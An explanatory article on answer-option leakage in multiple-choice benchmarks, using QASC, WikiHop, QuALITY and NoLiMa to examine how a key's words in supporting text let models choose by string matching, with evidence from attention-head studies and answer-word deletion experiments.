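# Answer-option leakage: when the correct choice of a multiple-choice item appears in its supporting text

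## What is answer-option leakage, and how does it get into a benchmark?

Answer-option leakage is a flaw in multiple-choice tests with supporting text. It occurs when the wording of the correct option appears in that text and the wording of the wrong options appears less or not at all. A test-taker can then find the correct option by looking for shared words, without working out what the text implies. The flaw matters mostly for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to measure and compare language models (the programs behind chatbots). Researchers like multiple choice because a program can mark it, but the mark records only which option the model chose, so on a benchmark with this flaw they may credit a model with reasoning it never did.

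QASC, a benchmark of 9,980 school-science questions, supplies a clear example. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *QASC*, open with the question "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?" Eight options go with it, of which they print four: "electricity production", "erosion prevention", "transfer of electrons" and "reduce acidity of food". Two sentences support the answer:

> Differential heating of air produces wind.
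>
> Wind is used for producing electricity.

An *item* is a question together with its supporting text, options and marked answer. The supporting text is the item's *context*. Here it consists of two *gold facts*, meaning facts that the benchmark's authors marked as sufficient to answer the item. The correct option, "electricity production", is the *key*, and every wrong option is a *distractor*.

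Uneven heating of air makes wind, and wind makes electricity, so a careful reader concludes that uneven heating can be used to make electricity. This is *inference*, which means choosing an option because the statements in the context support it as the answer.

A reader can find the key without seeing the question by looking for each option's words in the two facts. "Electricity" is there, and "producing" differs from "production" only in its ending. The facts don't mention erosion, acidity, food or electrons. Two of the distractors share the word "of" with the facts, but it is too common to suggest an answer. This is *matching*, which means choosing an option because its words occur in the context, whatever the sentences around them mean.

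Both readers give the same answer, so they get the same score. A passage that contains the answer's words usually supports the answer too, but not always. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models that answer from retrieved passages, reports a check in which one researcher read 200 contexts for questions from two open-answer sets. All 200 contained the expected answer as a string, but in 8 of them (4%) the passages did not support it, because they either contradicted the answer on record or mentioned the right name in the wrong relation. String matching would still find the answer in those 8, but a reader could not infer it from the passages. The questions were not multiple-choice, but the same problem can occur in multiple-choice items.

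### Why the key's presence is not the problem

For an item like the wind one, the supporting text has to contain the correct answer or a paraphrase of it. Khot and colleagues describe their questions as a chain with three terms. The seed fact links *x* (differential heating of air) to *y* (wind), the second fact links *y* to *z* (electricity), and the question gives *x* and asks for *z*. If neither fact mentioned electricity in any wording, reasoning over the two could not arrive at it. The flaw therefore can't be defined as the answer's presence in the text, or fixed by taking the answer out. Matching the options against the text works because the correct answer is the only option that appears there.

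*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced WikiHop, a benchmark in which every option, right or wrong, occurs in the supporting documents. Its sample question asks for the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, with Iran, India, Pakistan and Somalia among the options. One document places the gardens in Mumbai, and another places Mumbai in India. A third, about the Arabian Sea, lists Pakistan, Iran, Somalia and India as the countries around it. Checking which options occur in the text doesn't reveal the correct answer, because they all do.

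In that printed sample, India appears in two documents and the other three countries in one each, so a matcher that counted mentions would still pick the right answer. This is only one sample, but it shows why the definition needs the words "or appears less". Even when the key is not the only option in the text, it can still appear more often than the distractors, which is a milder form of the same asymmetry.

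In some benchmarks, matching an option's words to the text hardly helps to find the answer. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains four-option questions on stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Always choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the article scored 26.6%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The length of the articles is probably part of the reason, since an article that long contains many of the words anyone would use in an option about it, true or false.

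Sometimes a test should measure whether people can find information in a text. If an item supplies a train timetable and asks when the last train leaves, the answer should be in the timetable. But the timetable also lists other trains, so the test-taker needs the question to know which time to choose. A fair way to separate lookup from leakage is therefore to check whether the test-taker needs the question to find the answer.

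In an intermediate case, a reader finds the sentence that most resembles the question and takes the answer from it. This is a weakness in a benchmark, although the reader still has to read the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) reports how often that sentence held the answer in a range of datasets, and suggests that a dataset may be an unbalanced test of language understanding if questions answerable this way are markedly easier.

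How much lookup is acceptable depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Pang and colleagues wanted to test understanding of a whole document, so they counted it against a question if a person could find the answer with a browser's search box. QASC was meant to test whether a solver can combine two facts, which a solver does not do if it picks "electricity production" because "electricity" is on the page.

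### How QASC's items came to leak

Khot and colleagues wanted questions that need two facts but whose wording gives little hint of which two. They started with 928 seed facts, hand-picked from collections of school science, and gave each crowd worker one of them. The worker then searched a corpus of 17 million web sentences for a second fact. A program rejected any second fact that did not share a significant word with the seed fact. In the worked example from the paper's appendix, the seed fact is "pesticides cause pollution". The program rejects "Tigers are fierce and harmful animals" and accepts "Air pollution harms animals".

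Next the worker combined the pair into a composed fact, which had to leave out the bridge term, the word the pair had in common. The bridge term is "pollution" in the appendix example and "wind" in the item about heating air. In the appendix example, "pesticides can harm animals" passes the check, but "pollutants can harm animals" fails because it contains a form of the bridge term.

In the last step, the worker turned the composed fact into a question and an answer by putting some of its words in the question and others in the answer. The instructions described this as "a simple rearrangement of words". For example, "Pesticides can harm animals" becomes "What can harm animals?", with "pesticides" as the correct answer. Another check ensured that the bridge term had not reappeared in either part.

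The composed fact is roughly what remains of two facts once the bridge term is dropped, so most of its content words come from one fact or the other. The key is a piece of the composed fact, so its words also appear in the gold facts unless the worker rephrased something along the way. Dropping the bridge term guards against a different problem, questions answerable from a single fact, and leaves the two ends of the chain unchanged.

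The items that Khot and colleagues print bear this out:

| What the question asks | Key | Where the key's words stand |
|---|---|---|
| What differential heating of air can be harnessed for | electricity production | second fact |
| What can trigger an immune response | transplanted organs | seed fact |
| What makes the ground shake | movement of tectonic plates | second fact |
| What forms caverns by dissolving limestone | carbon dioxide in groundwater | "carbon dioxide" in the second fact, "groundwater" in the seed fact |
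| Where organisms must adapt to salt in the water | estuaries | second fact |

The "transplanted organs" item runs the chain in the other direction. Its seed fact is "Antigens are found on cancer cells and the cells of transplanted organs," and its second fact is "Anything that can trigger an immune response is called an antigen." The question gives the end of the chain, the immune response, and the answer is the beginning, so the key is in the seed fact. A search of only the second fact will miss items like this one. A search for the whole key as one unbroken phrase would miss the caverns item, because the key's words are spread over both facts.

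That explains why the key appears in the facts, but for a leak, the distractors must also be missing from them. The workers wrote three distractors for each question, at least one of which had to fool one of two question-answering systems. These distractors were too easy once a system had the right context. BERT, a language model of that period that researchers could train further for a given task, reached 86.4% on the four-option version after training on the questions and with a good method of searching for facts.

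Khot and colleagues therefore wrote a program to expand every item to eight options, using the keys of other questions as candidates. To avoid adding a second correct answer, the program drew only on the 300 questions least similar to the one at hand, measuring similarity by the words their source facts shared. It then kept candidates of about the same length as the key and favoured those that BERT models scored highest. Accuracy on the expanded version fell to 72.9%.

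Together, these individually sensible decisions nearly guarantee the asymmetry. The program takes each distractor phrase from another pair of facts, which it picks because that pair shares so few words with the item's own. The phrase would therefore appear in the item's facts only by coincidence.

The caverns item has distractors from both a worker and the program. The worker wrote "oxygen in groundwater", "pure oxygen" and "magma in groundwater", two of which reuse "groundwater" from the seed fact. The program added "basic building blocks of life", "At the peak of a mountain", "underground systems" and a phrase about something with a head, thorax and abdomen. Apart from "a" and "and", none of the words in the program's distractors appears in either fact. The worker's distractors overlap more with the facts, but word matching still identifies the key, because every word of the key is in the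 facts while "oxygen" and "magma" are not.

The worker who wrote the "transplanted organs" item chose less helpful distractors ("desire", "pain" and "death"), so human authorship alone does not protect an item. The program supplied at least four of the seven distractors in each item. It supplied all seven for another 2,774 questions, which Khot and colleagues had rejected and later restored.

### Putting the gold facts in the prompt

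In the task as Khot and colleagues set it, most of this was hidden, because a system received only the question and the options and had to find its own facts among the 17 million sentences. An ordinary search placed both gold facts among its top ten results for only 2.9% of questions, and even an improved two-step search did so for only 44.4%.

Their systems also searched separately for each option, with the option's own words in the query. The option "erosion prevention" would bring in sentences about erosion, and "electricity production" would bring in sentences about electricity. Because every option had its own supporting text, the appearance of an option's words in that text was little evidence that the option was correct. A system had to compare how well each option's sentences connected to the question.

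The leak is easy to see when a prompt gives the model the gold facts instead of making it search for them. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) includes several such templates for QASC. One lists "Fact 1" and "Fact 2", then asks the question "given the two facts above". Another presents the facts as hints from a teacher. Others supply the composed fact instead, with a note that this was not the dataset's intended task. These can put the answer in the prompt itself, as one does with the wind item: if differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production, then differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?

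There can be good reasons to supply the facts. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) tested whether models can infer that A leads to C from the facts that A leads to B and B leads to C. If the model first has to find those facts, a wrong answer may only mean that the search failed. Supplying both facts rules that out, but the model may then pick the correct choice because it appears in the text, without making the inference. Mehrafarin and colleagues reported that the correct choice is present in one of the facts in most cases, and that accuracy fell when they deleted it.

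So whether QASC has the flaw depends partly on how a researcher uses it. The keys and distractors are worded the same in both set-ups, but the context differs. Two short sentences that contain the key and almost nothing from the distractors are about the worst context a researcher could choose. A reported QASC score therefore needs a note on what text the model saw.

### Other routes into a benchmark

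A writer can produce the same flaw without an elaborate pipeline, by choosing a phrase from the passage as the key and making up distractors from general knowledge. SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting paragraphs, has an item with the key "mesophilic organisms" and the distractors "viruses", "protozoa" and "gymnosperms"; its paragraph opens with "Mesophiles". Language models that write questions can introduce the flaw as easily as people. One template in the collection *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* has a model write a multiple-choice question for an article, including the options and answer, with no guidance on where the distractors should come from. Writing from a passage does not have to produce the flaw, since QuALITY's writers worked from passages too.

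Retrieval can also introduce the asymmetry after the question is written. Many systems search a collection of documents and put the best passages in the prompt. If the search query includes the answer options, as is common in medical question answering, the options help select the context. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) searched with the question and all four options joined together, and gave the model the top three passages. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise compared passages with the question and its options, and kept the top five.

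Leakage can occur even when the search query includes every answer option. A search engine favours passages that match the query as a whole, and a passage about the disease in the question is more likely to name the correct treatment than the three incorrect ones. The retrieved context may then contain the key but not the distractors. This is hard to diagnose because a passage that names the right treatment for the disease may also be good evidence. The wording alone doesn't show which it is, so one has to check whether the passage supports the key or only mentions it.

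*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) requires the search to use only the question, and names two earlier medical evaluations that had searched with the options. Xiong, Jin and colleagues objected that searching with the options is unrealistic, because people with real medical questions do not have a list of options. The rule also keeps the options from influencing which passages are found, although a search using only the question can still happen to find passages that name the correct option and none of the others.

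### Two different flaws with similar names

Researchers more often use "leakage" to mean that test items have ended up in a model's training data, which is also called contamination. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused this kind of leakage in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*. They took 600 benchmark questions that a model had answered wrongly, trained the model further on 300 of them, and tested which detection methods could identify those 300.

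Contamination in this sense depends on the model as well as the item, so the same item can be contaminated for one model and new to another. Answer-option leakage depends only on the item and its context, so it is present for every model that reads them, including models whose training ended before anyone wrote the item. Keeping a test secret prevents contamination, but it doesn't remove the leakage when the correct answer is the only option that appears in the passage.

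"Shortcut" is a broader term that causes similar confusion. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, distinguish two shortcuts in multiple-choice questions. In the lexical-overlap shortcut, a model picks the option that shares the most words with the context and the question, which is almost the same as matching as defined here. In the word-label shortcut, a model relies on words in the options that tend to go with right or wrong answers, so it doesn't need the context. In RACE, a set of English exam questions, the word most strongly associated with right or wrong answers was "and".

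*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a cue in the options alone. But choosing the correct option without seeing the question is not always a bad sign. In one example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model may use a shortcut and choose the soda because it is the only drink. Or it may work out that the missing question is probably about recycling, in which case it has more or less answered the question. When Balepur and colleagues set aside cases where a model inferred the question, the share of items with shortcuts in TruthfulQA, a benchmark on common misconceptions, fell from 83% to 6%.

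A model may also see the question and options but not the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) found that such systems do significantly better than chance on several reading tests, partly because some distractors are poor. All these ways of scoring work without the context, whereas answer-option leakage depends on it, because the correct option appears there.

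An audit for one flaw can therefore miss the others. Balepur and colleagues examined 12 benchmarks, including QASC, but they define an item as a question and its options, without supporting text. A QASC item could pass their checks for contamination and shortcuts and still reveal the correct answer once a researcher adds the gold facts.

A made-up item keeps the three flaws apart. Let the facts be "Tovels produce marn" and "Marn is used for making quib", let the question be what tovels can help to make, and let the options be quib, fenna, drosk and plim. No model has trained on this item, and nobody could guess the key from four nonsense words. Matching still finds "quib" at once. (So does inference, which is why a correct answer here tells a researcher so little.)

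QASC's defence against guessing from the options alone made answer-option leakage worse. Khot and colleagues used the correct answers to other questions as distractors. This mostly worked, as a baseline that chose the odd one out scored 18.0% on the test set, where chance is 12.5%. But those distractors were phrases from other items' facts, so when a prompt contains the facts for the question being asked, a model can rule them out by matching the options against the text.

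## How does a matching string help a model choose?

When an option's words appear in the context, the match can help a model in two ways. In *selection*, the model favours the option because it occurs in the context. In *lookup*, the model uses the option's words to find the sentence that contains them, and can then use the information in that sentence.

A made-up item has the facts "Tovels produce marn" and "Marn is used for making quib", and the options are quib, fenna, drosk and plim. In selection, the model picks "quib" because no other option appears in the text. In lookup, the model uses "quib" to find the second fact and still has to connect marn with tovels. If the second fact said that marn ruins quib, selection would still pick "quib", but a model that looked up the sentence and read it would have a reason not to.

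So selection is matching in the strict sense, while lookup may be the first step of an inference. A model may well do both at once. Context length also matters, since there is almost nothing to look up in two short sentences, but finding the right sentence in a 30,000-token text can be most of the task.

### How attention finds a repeated string

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Attention moves information from one token to another, and each layer contains many attention heads that do this in parallel. A head compares a vector from the current token with a vector from every earlier token. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, then adds up information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect copies from it, as *Listening to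 the Wise Few* (2024) explains.

Some heads use this to continue a string that has occurred before. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) credits Olsson and colleagues with identifying these *induction heads* in 2022. Suppose a model splits "quib" into the tokens "qu" and "ib":

1. While the model processes the facts, a head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. The vector for "ib" now carries the information that "qu" came just before.
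2. Later the model reaches "qu" again, perhaps in the list of options. An induction head in a higher layer gives most of its weight to tokens that followed an earlier "qu", which here means "ib".
3. The head copies "ib" forward, and the model assigns a higher probability to "ib" as the next token.

None of this requires the model to know what quib is, so it works as well for nonsense words as for real ones.

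*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) looked for attention heads that copy over long distances. The test hides a short answer in a long irrelevant text, asks the model about it, and scores each head by the share of the answer's tokens that the head copies into the output. *DySCO* (2026) reports that these *retrieval heads* make up under 5% of all heads. According to the summary in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), switching them off sharply reduced factual accuracy on long texts, while switching off other heads did not.

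In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what such heads respond to. They selected the 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads that attended most strongly from a question to its answer in a long text. When a question token also occurred in the text, these heads put 9.0% of that token's attention right after the match, compared with 0.4% for the other heads and 0.05% by chance. In Qwen2.5, the selected heads attended to the matching token itself. Disabling the 16 Llama heads lowered the model's score on a set of long-text questions from 82.5 to 54.4, while disabling 16 random heads from the same layers typically left it at about 79.

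Literal copying is probably only part of the mechanism. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that a score based on copied tokens can miss attention heads that work with paraphrases, and *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) cites earlier work that found heads copying concepts rather than single tokens. A paraphrased key may therefore still draw attention to the right sentence, though less strongly than an exact copy would.

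Experiments have shown that models contain attention heads that find repeated strings, and that models rely on these heads in long texts. The experiments used open questions without answer options, so we can only infer that the same heads connect an option to the context. This inference is fairly safe because the heads respond to repeated tokens, and an option is also made of tokens.

A further result from Ma and colleagues suggests why an option could be especially useful when an answer depends on several facts. They used chains of statements in which each variable takes its value from the one before. Searching with the question's tokens reached the first statement of a chain but not the later ones. Llama could follow a chain but often failed to find all of it. When the researchers placed every statement of the chain in the 2,048 tokens that Llama was allowed to read, its score on texts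 of 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8. It scored 60.8 when given the full text.

In the QASC item on heating air, the words of the question lead to the fact about wind, and "electricity" in the correct option leads to the other fact. The options supply a search term for the end of the chain that the question leaves out. Ma and colleagues did not test this, but it follows naturally from their findings.

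### Scoring the option's text and naming a letter

Researchers commonly get an answer from a model in one of two ways, and a match probably works differently in each.

Option-text scoring computes how probable the model finds each option's wording as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. Copying raises these probabilities. "Qu" becomes more likely because the facts contain it, and once "qu" is there, an induction head makes "ib" more likely too. Copying does not raise the probability of "Fenna" in this way. The model would probably favour "quib" even without the question. Dividing the score by the option's length, a common correction, would not remove the advantage.

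In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model has to produce one of the letters. Copying "quib" from the facts doesn't produce an "A", so the model still has to get from the matching option to its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, traced part of this process in two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors, on school-science questions. Right after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. Probes could identify the letter only later, shortly before the model answered.

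Wong and colleagues checked this by shuffling the letters but leaving the options in place. At the end of the option list, the probe identified the chosen option's position but not its new letter. Near the answer, it identified the letter but not the position. The models apparently choose an option first and then attach the letter.

Other researchers have found heads that take part in this last step. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably affected the answer letters. *Listening to the Wise Few* describes heads that pick a label by its option's content. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports heads in the model Chinchilla that relied partly on an option's place in the list.

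To understand leakage, we need to know what makes a model favour an option before it identifies that option's letter. Wong and colleagues used one task that closely resembles a leaked item. It states "This object is white", asks for the object's colour, and offers white, grey, black and brown. Only the correct colour appears before the options. The researchers warn that the internal difference between right and wrong options in this task may simply reflect whether a colour appeared in the question.

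A probe trained on the science questions, where word overlap is a weaker clue to the answer, also worked unchanged on the colours, separating right from wrong perfectly in the middle and late layers. The same internal signal therefore marks both a correct science answer and a repeated colour, as expected if a model's general judgement of an option depends partly on whether it appears in the prompt. But a model that understood the sentence about the white object would produce the same signal, so the result does not establish that the model chose by matching strings.

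It is unclear whether a matching string influences a model less when the model answers with a letter than when each option's text is scored. It might, because the match affects the text's score directly but can affect the letter only by first influencing the choice between options. A researcher could test this by scoring the same leaked items both ways, with and without the question.

### Finding a sentence without shared words

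The clearest evidence on lookup comes from *NoLiMa* (2025), a benchmark by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues. Tests of long-text reading often hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long text and ask about it using some of the same words. In each of NoLiMa's 58 question-needle pairs, the question and the needle share as few words as possible. In one pair, the needle is that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't mention Dresden, so a model has to know that the opera house is there. A harder, two-hop version of the question replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

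Most models could do this in short texts but got much worse as the text grew. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models in the original study fell below half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Modarressi and colleagues then gave Llama 3.3 70B four names to choose from. One came from the needle and three from the surrounding text. Accuracy at 32K rose steeply, and most of the rise survives a correction for lucky guesses:

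| Question type | No options | Four names as options | Four names, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 56.2% | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| Two-hop | 25.9% | 87.2% | 82.9% |

The last column is adjusted for guessing, on the assumption that a model that doesn't know the answer picks one of the four names at random and is right 25% of the time. For the two-hop questions this gives (87.2 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 82.9%. Under the same assumption, if the options had only let the model guess on every question it would otherwise have missed, accuracy would have reached only about 44% on two-hop questions and 67% on one-hop questions.

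All four names occur in the text, as WikiHop's options do, so their presence alone doesn't reveal the answer. Lookup explains the gain better. Without options, the model has to get from "Saxony" to a sentence about an opera house somewhere in 32,000 tokens. Given the names, it can find that sentence by exact match and then only has to recognise that someone living beside the Semper Opera House has been to Saxony. Evidently it could usually do this, since it answered most of these questions correctly once it had the names.

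This conclusion is still inferred from accuracy, because the test did not record which parts of the text the model attended to. The names may also differ in other ways. A name planted in one inserted sentence may occur less often than the name of a character in the surrounding story, or may stand out for some other reason. Giving the model the text and the four names without the question would show how much these differences affect its choice.

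A match can also mislead a model. In another test, Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence that repeated the question's keyword (Dresden, in the example). This reduced GPT-4o's *effective length*, the longest text at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-text score, from 8K to 1K tokens, even though GPT-4o was among the best models in the study. Similarly, a distractor whose words occur in the context could draw a model towards an irrelevant sentence, which is one reason it matters whether the distractors appear there as well as the correct option.

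### How newer models do on NoLiMa

Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* repository extended the results to further models until July 2025. These are some of the scores on the full benchmark, without written reasoning:

| Model | Short texts | 8K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4% | 68.2% | 48.4% |
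| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-4.1 had an effective length of 16K, twice that of GPT-4o, and still scored 64.7% at 128K. But Llama 4 Maverick, which accepts up to a million tokens, did worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B at every length.

Adobe Research tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on the ten hardest pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 100% on short texts and 58.5% at 32K, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%. GPT-4o scored 38.5% on these pairs at 32K. The comparison somewhat favors o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the pairs were chosen for being difficult in earlier evaluations. Writing out steps also doesn't guarantee that a model will find the sentence. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on the hard pairs from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4K, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32K.

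Most of the results from 2026 come from small open models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on NoLiMa and on a conventional retrieval task, in which the model must find one labelled value among many similar ones. The label in the question also appears in the text. Qwen3-4B averaged 99.6% on the conventional task and 16.1% on NoLiMa, and Ministral-8B averaged 89.4% and 11.5%. The gap is too large for text length to explain, especially since the conventional averages include texts twice as long as any in the NoLiMa runs. However, the two tasks differ in more than shared words, because NoLiMa also requires world knowledge.

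Zhang and colleagues also narrowed the gap without retraining. Their method uses the model's attention to rank the sentences by relevance to the question, then changes the position information so that the relevant ones count as closer to the question. This raised the NoLiMa average of Qwen2.5-7B from 28.5% to 46.1%. The model's knowledge and the text didn't change, so at least part of the original failure came from not finding the relevant sentence.

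LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 32K Leaderboard* lists another small model, OpenBMB's MiniCPM-SALA, at 54.5%, above the older and much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Ma and colleagues measured 31.7% at 8K for Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 34.8% when they used 16 of its heads to select 2,048 tokens for it to read, and 9.0% when they used a standard keyword search instead. They describe these heads as token-matching, so the matching must be looser than a search for identical words.

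By mid-2025, the best large models had become clearly better at finding a sentence that shares no words with the question, but they still did worse on long texts than on short ones. Small models still had great difficulty with the task in 2026. These results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may do far better and may no longer need a literal match.

The short-text scores apply best to an item with two short gold facts. Large models scored close to 100% on short texts without any shared words, so a matching option can hardly help them find one of two facts. If the option still helps such a model, it is more likely to be helping with selection than with lookup. Lookup may still matter for weaker models. Gemma 3 4B, for example, scored 73.6% on NoLiMa's short texts, though these ran from 250 to 1,000 tokens, much longer than a pair of facts.

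### What reasoning models copy from their prompts

A reasoning model's lookup is partly visible because the model can quote the prompt in its written reasoning, called the trace. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much seven models quoted the prompt while solving arithmetic word problems without answer options. The relevant conditions were scattered through a long text full of irrelevant numbers. A program generated the problems, so the researchers knew exactly which passages each solution required.

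Copying can be measured as the share of sliding windows of consecutive tokens in a model's trace that appear word for word in the prompt. With three-token windows and 8K-token prompts, this share ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose for all seven models as the prompt grew, reaching 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus at 64K. Three-token matches can happen by chance, particularly in text full of similar sentences about numbers, but ten-token matches rarely do. At 64K, 52.7% of the ten-token windows in Qwen3.5-9B's traces still matched the prompt.

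Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64K, accuracy was between 55% and 64% in traces where less than 40% of the ten-token windows were copies. Above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero, while the traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern among problems with equal numbers of steps, which is evidence against harder problems causing both the copying and the errors. However, a model might start copying after its reasoning has gone wrong, and the copying might do little further damage.

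Accuracy was related to which text the model copied as well as how much. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and five of the six other models, correct traces contained more text from the passages needed for the solution and less from the filler. Fang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3.5 models with a reward for overlap with the needed passages and a penalty for overlap with the rest. Average scores on five benchmarks were up to 4.6 points higher than with training that rewarded only correct answers. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, but the training changed both kinds of copying at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

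Copying from the context is poor evidence that a model is choosing an option because it appeared there. A model that quotes the gold fact containing the key may be about to pick the option it has just seen, or it may be collecting a premise it needs, and the quotation looks the same in both cases.

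## What happened when researchers deleted the answer words?

A model that relies on finding the correct option in the context should do worse when that option's words are missing. *Answer-word deletion* tests this by removing those words from the context and leaving the question and options unchanged. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried it on QASC and presented the work at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2024.

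Mehrafarin and colleagues tested the chat versions of LLaMA 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and Flan-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion. They chose these models because other researchers can download them and repeat the experiments. Flan-T5 was also interesting because its developers had already trained it on QASC, which might have taught it to combine facts. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models reason.

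### The prompts

The study is about inferences from A to C through B, such as from uneven heating of air to electricity through wind.

Every prompt starts with an instruction to follow the demonstrations, followed by three demonstrations and a test question. In the fullest version, each demonstration contains a question, its options, the two gold facts, a deduction and the answer. One asks what type of water formation clouds form. Its facts are that beads of water form when water vapor condenses and that clouds consist of water vapor. The deduction, which begins with "Therefore", is that clouds form beads of water, and the answer is "beads". For the test question, the model gets only the question, options and facts, and has to write the deduction and answer. The researchers checked whether it chose the right letter.

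The deduction is QASC's composed fact with "Therefore" added at the start, so it usually contains the correct answer. A model that imitates the demonstrations will thus write the answer in a sentence before it picks an option.

One test question was "What is described in terms of temperature and water in the air?", and the correct answer was "climate". The question's first supporting fact was "Climate is generally described in terms of temperature and moisture", and its second was "Clouds are made of moisture and the moisture is from the water evaporating".

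Mehrafarin and colleagues first varied how much help the model received. With no facts, it saw only the question and the options. With fact 1 only, it also saw the sentence about climate, and with fact 2 only, the sentence about clouds. Some prompts left the deduction out of the demonstrations, so that the model went straight to the answer. Another gave no facts but told the model to think step by step. The scores on QASC were:

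| Prompt | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 7B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts, with deduction | 90% | 74% | 97% |
| Both facts, no deduction | 77% | 56% | 99% |
| Fact 1 only, no deduction | 71% | 46% | 94% |
| Fact 2 only, no deduction | 60% | 44% | 95% |
| No facts | 55% | 43% | 79% |
| No facts, "think step by step" | 46% | 37% | 79% |

The "no facts" row is a *no-context baseline*, the accuracy of a model that is given the question and options without supporting text. All three models scored well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among QASC's eight options, so they could answer many questions using school science learned in training. The facts still helped a great deal. Writing out a deduction raised the LLaMA models' accuracy by another 13 and 18 points, but made little difference to Flan-T5.

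### Deleting the key and deleting the links

The researchers then went back to the fullest prompt and deleted words from the facts of the test question. They left the demonstrations intact, so the model still saw three examples with complete facts.

One deletion removed the key. The other three removed words that link the parts of an item, either the question to one of the facts or the two facts to each other. If a model follows the chain from A to B to C, it should suffer when the links disappear. The table applies each rule to the climate item and gives the accuracy over all items, with the change from the intact prompt in brackets:

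| Deleted words | The climate item afterwards | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 7B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both facts intact | 90% | 74% | 97% |
| Words fact 1 shares with the question | Fact 1: "Climate generally moisture" | 85% (−5) | 45% (−29) | 93% (−4) |
| Words fact 2 shares with the question | Fact 2: "Clouds are made moisture moisture from evaporating" | 86% (−4) | 49% (−25) | 95% (−2) |
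| Words the two facts share | Fact 1: "Climate generally described in terms temperature"; fact 2: "Clouds are made the from the water evaporating" | 88% (−2) | 47% (−27) | 90% (−7) |
| The key | Fact 1: "is generally described in terms of temperature and moisture" | 75% (−15) | 40% (−34) | 83% (−14) |

Deleting the key reduced every model's performance the most. For LLaMA 2 13B and Flan-T5, the drop was at least twice as large as for any other deletion. The amount of text removed is unlikely to be the reason, at least judging by the climate item, where deleting the key removes one word from fact 1 and deleting the words shared with the question removes seven.

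LLaMA 2 7B, by contrast, lost 34 points when the researchers deleted the key, but it lost 25 to 29 points whichever links they deleted instead. Most of the 34-point loss may therefore reflect a general difficulty with damaged facts. Only the remaining 5 to 9 points clearly have to do with the answer words, so the full 34 would overstate the effect of answer-option leakage.

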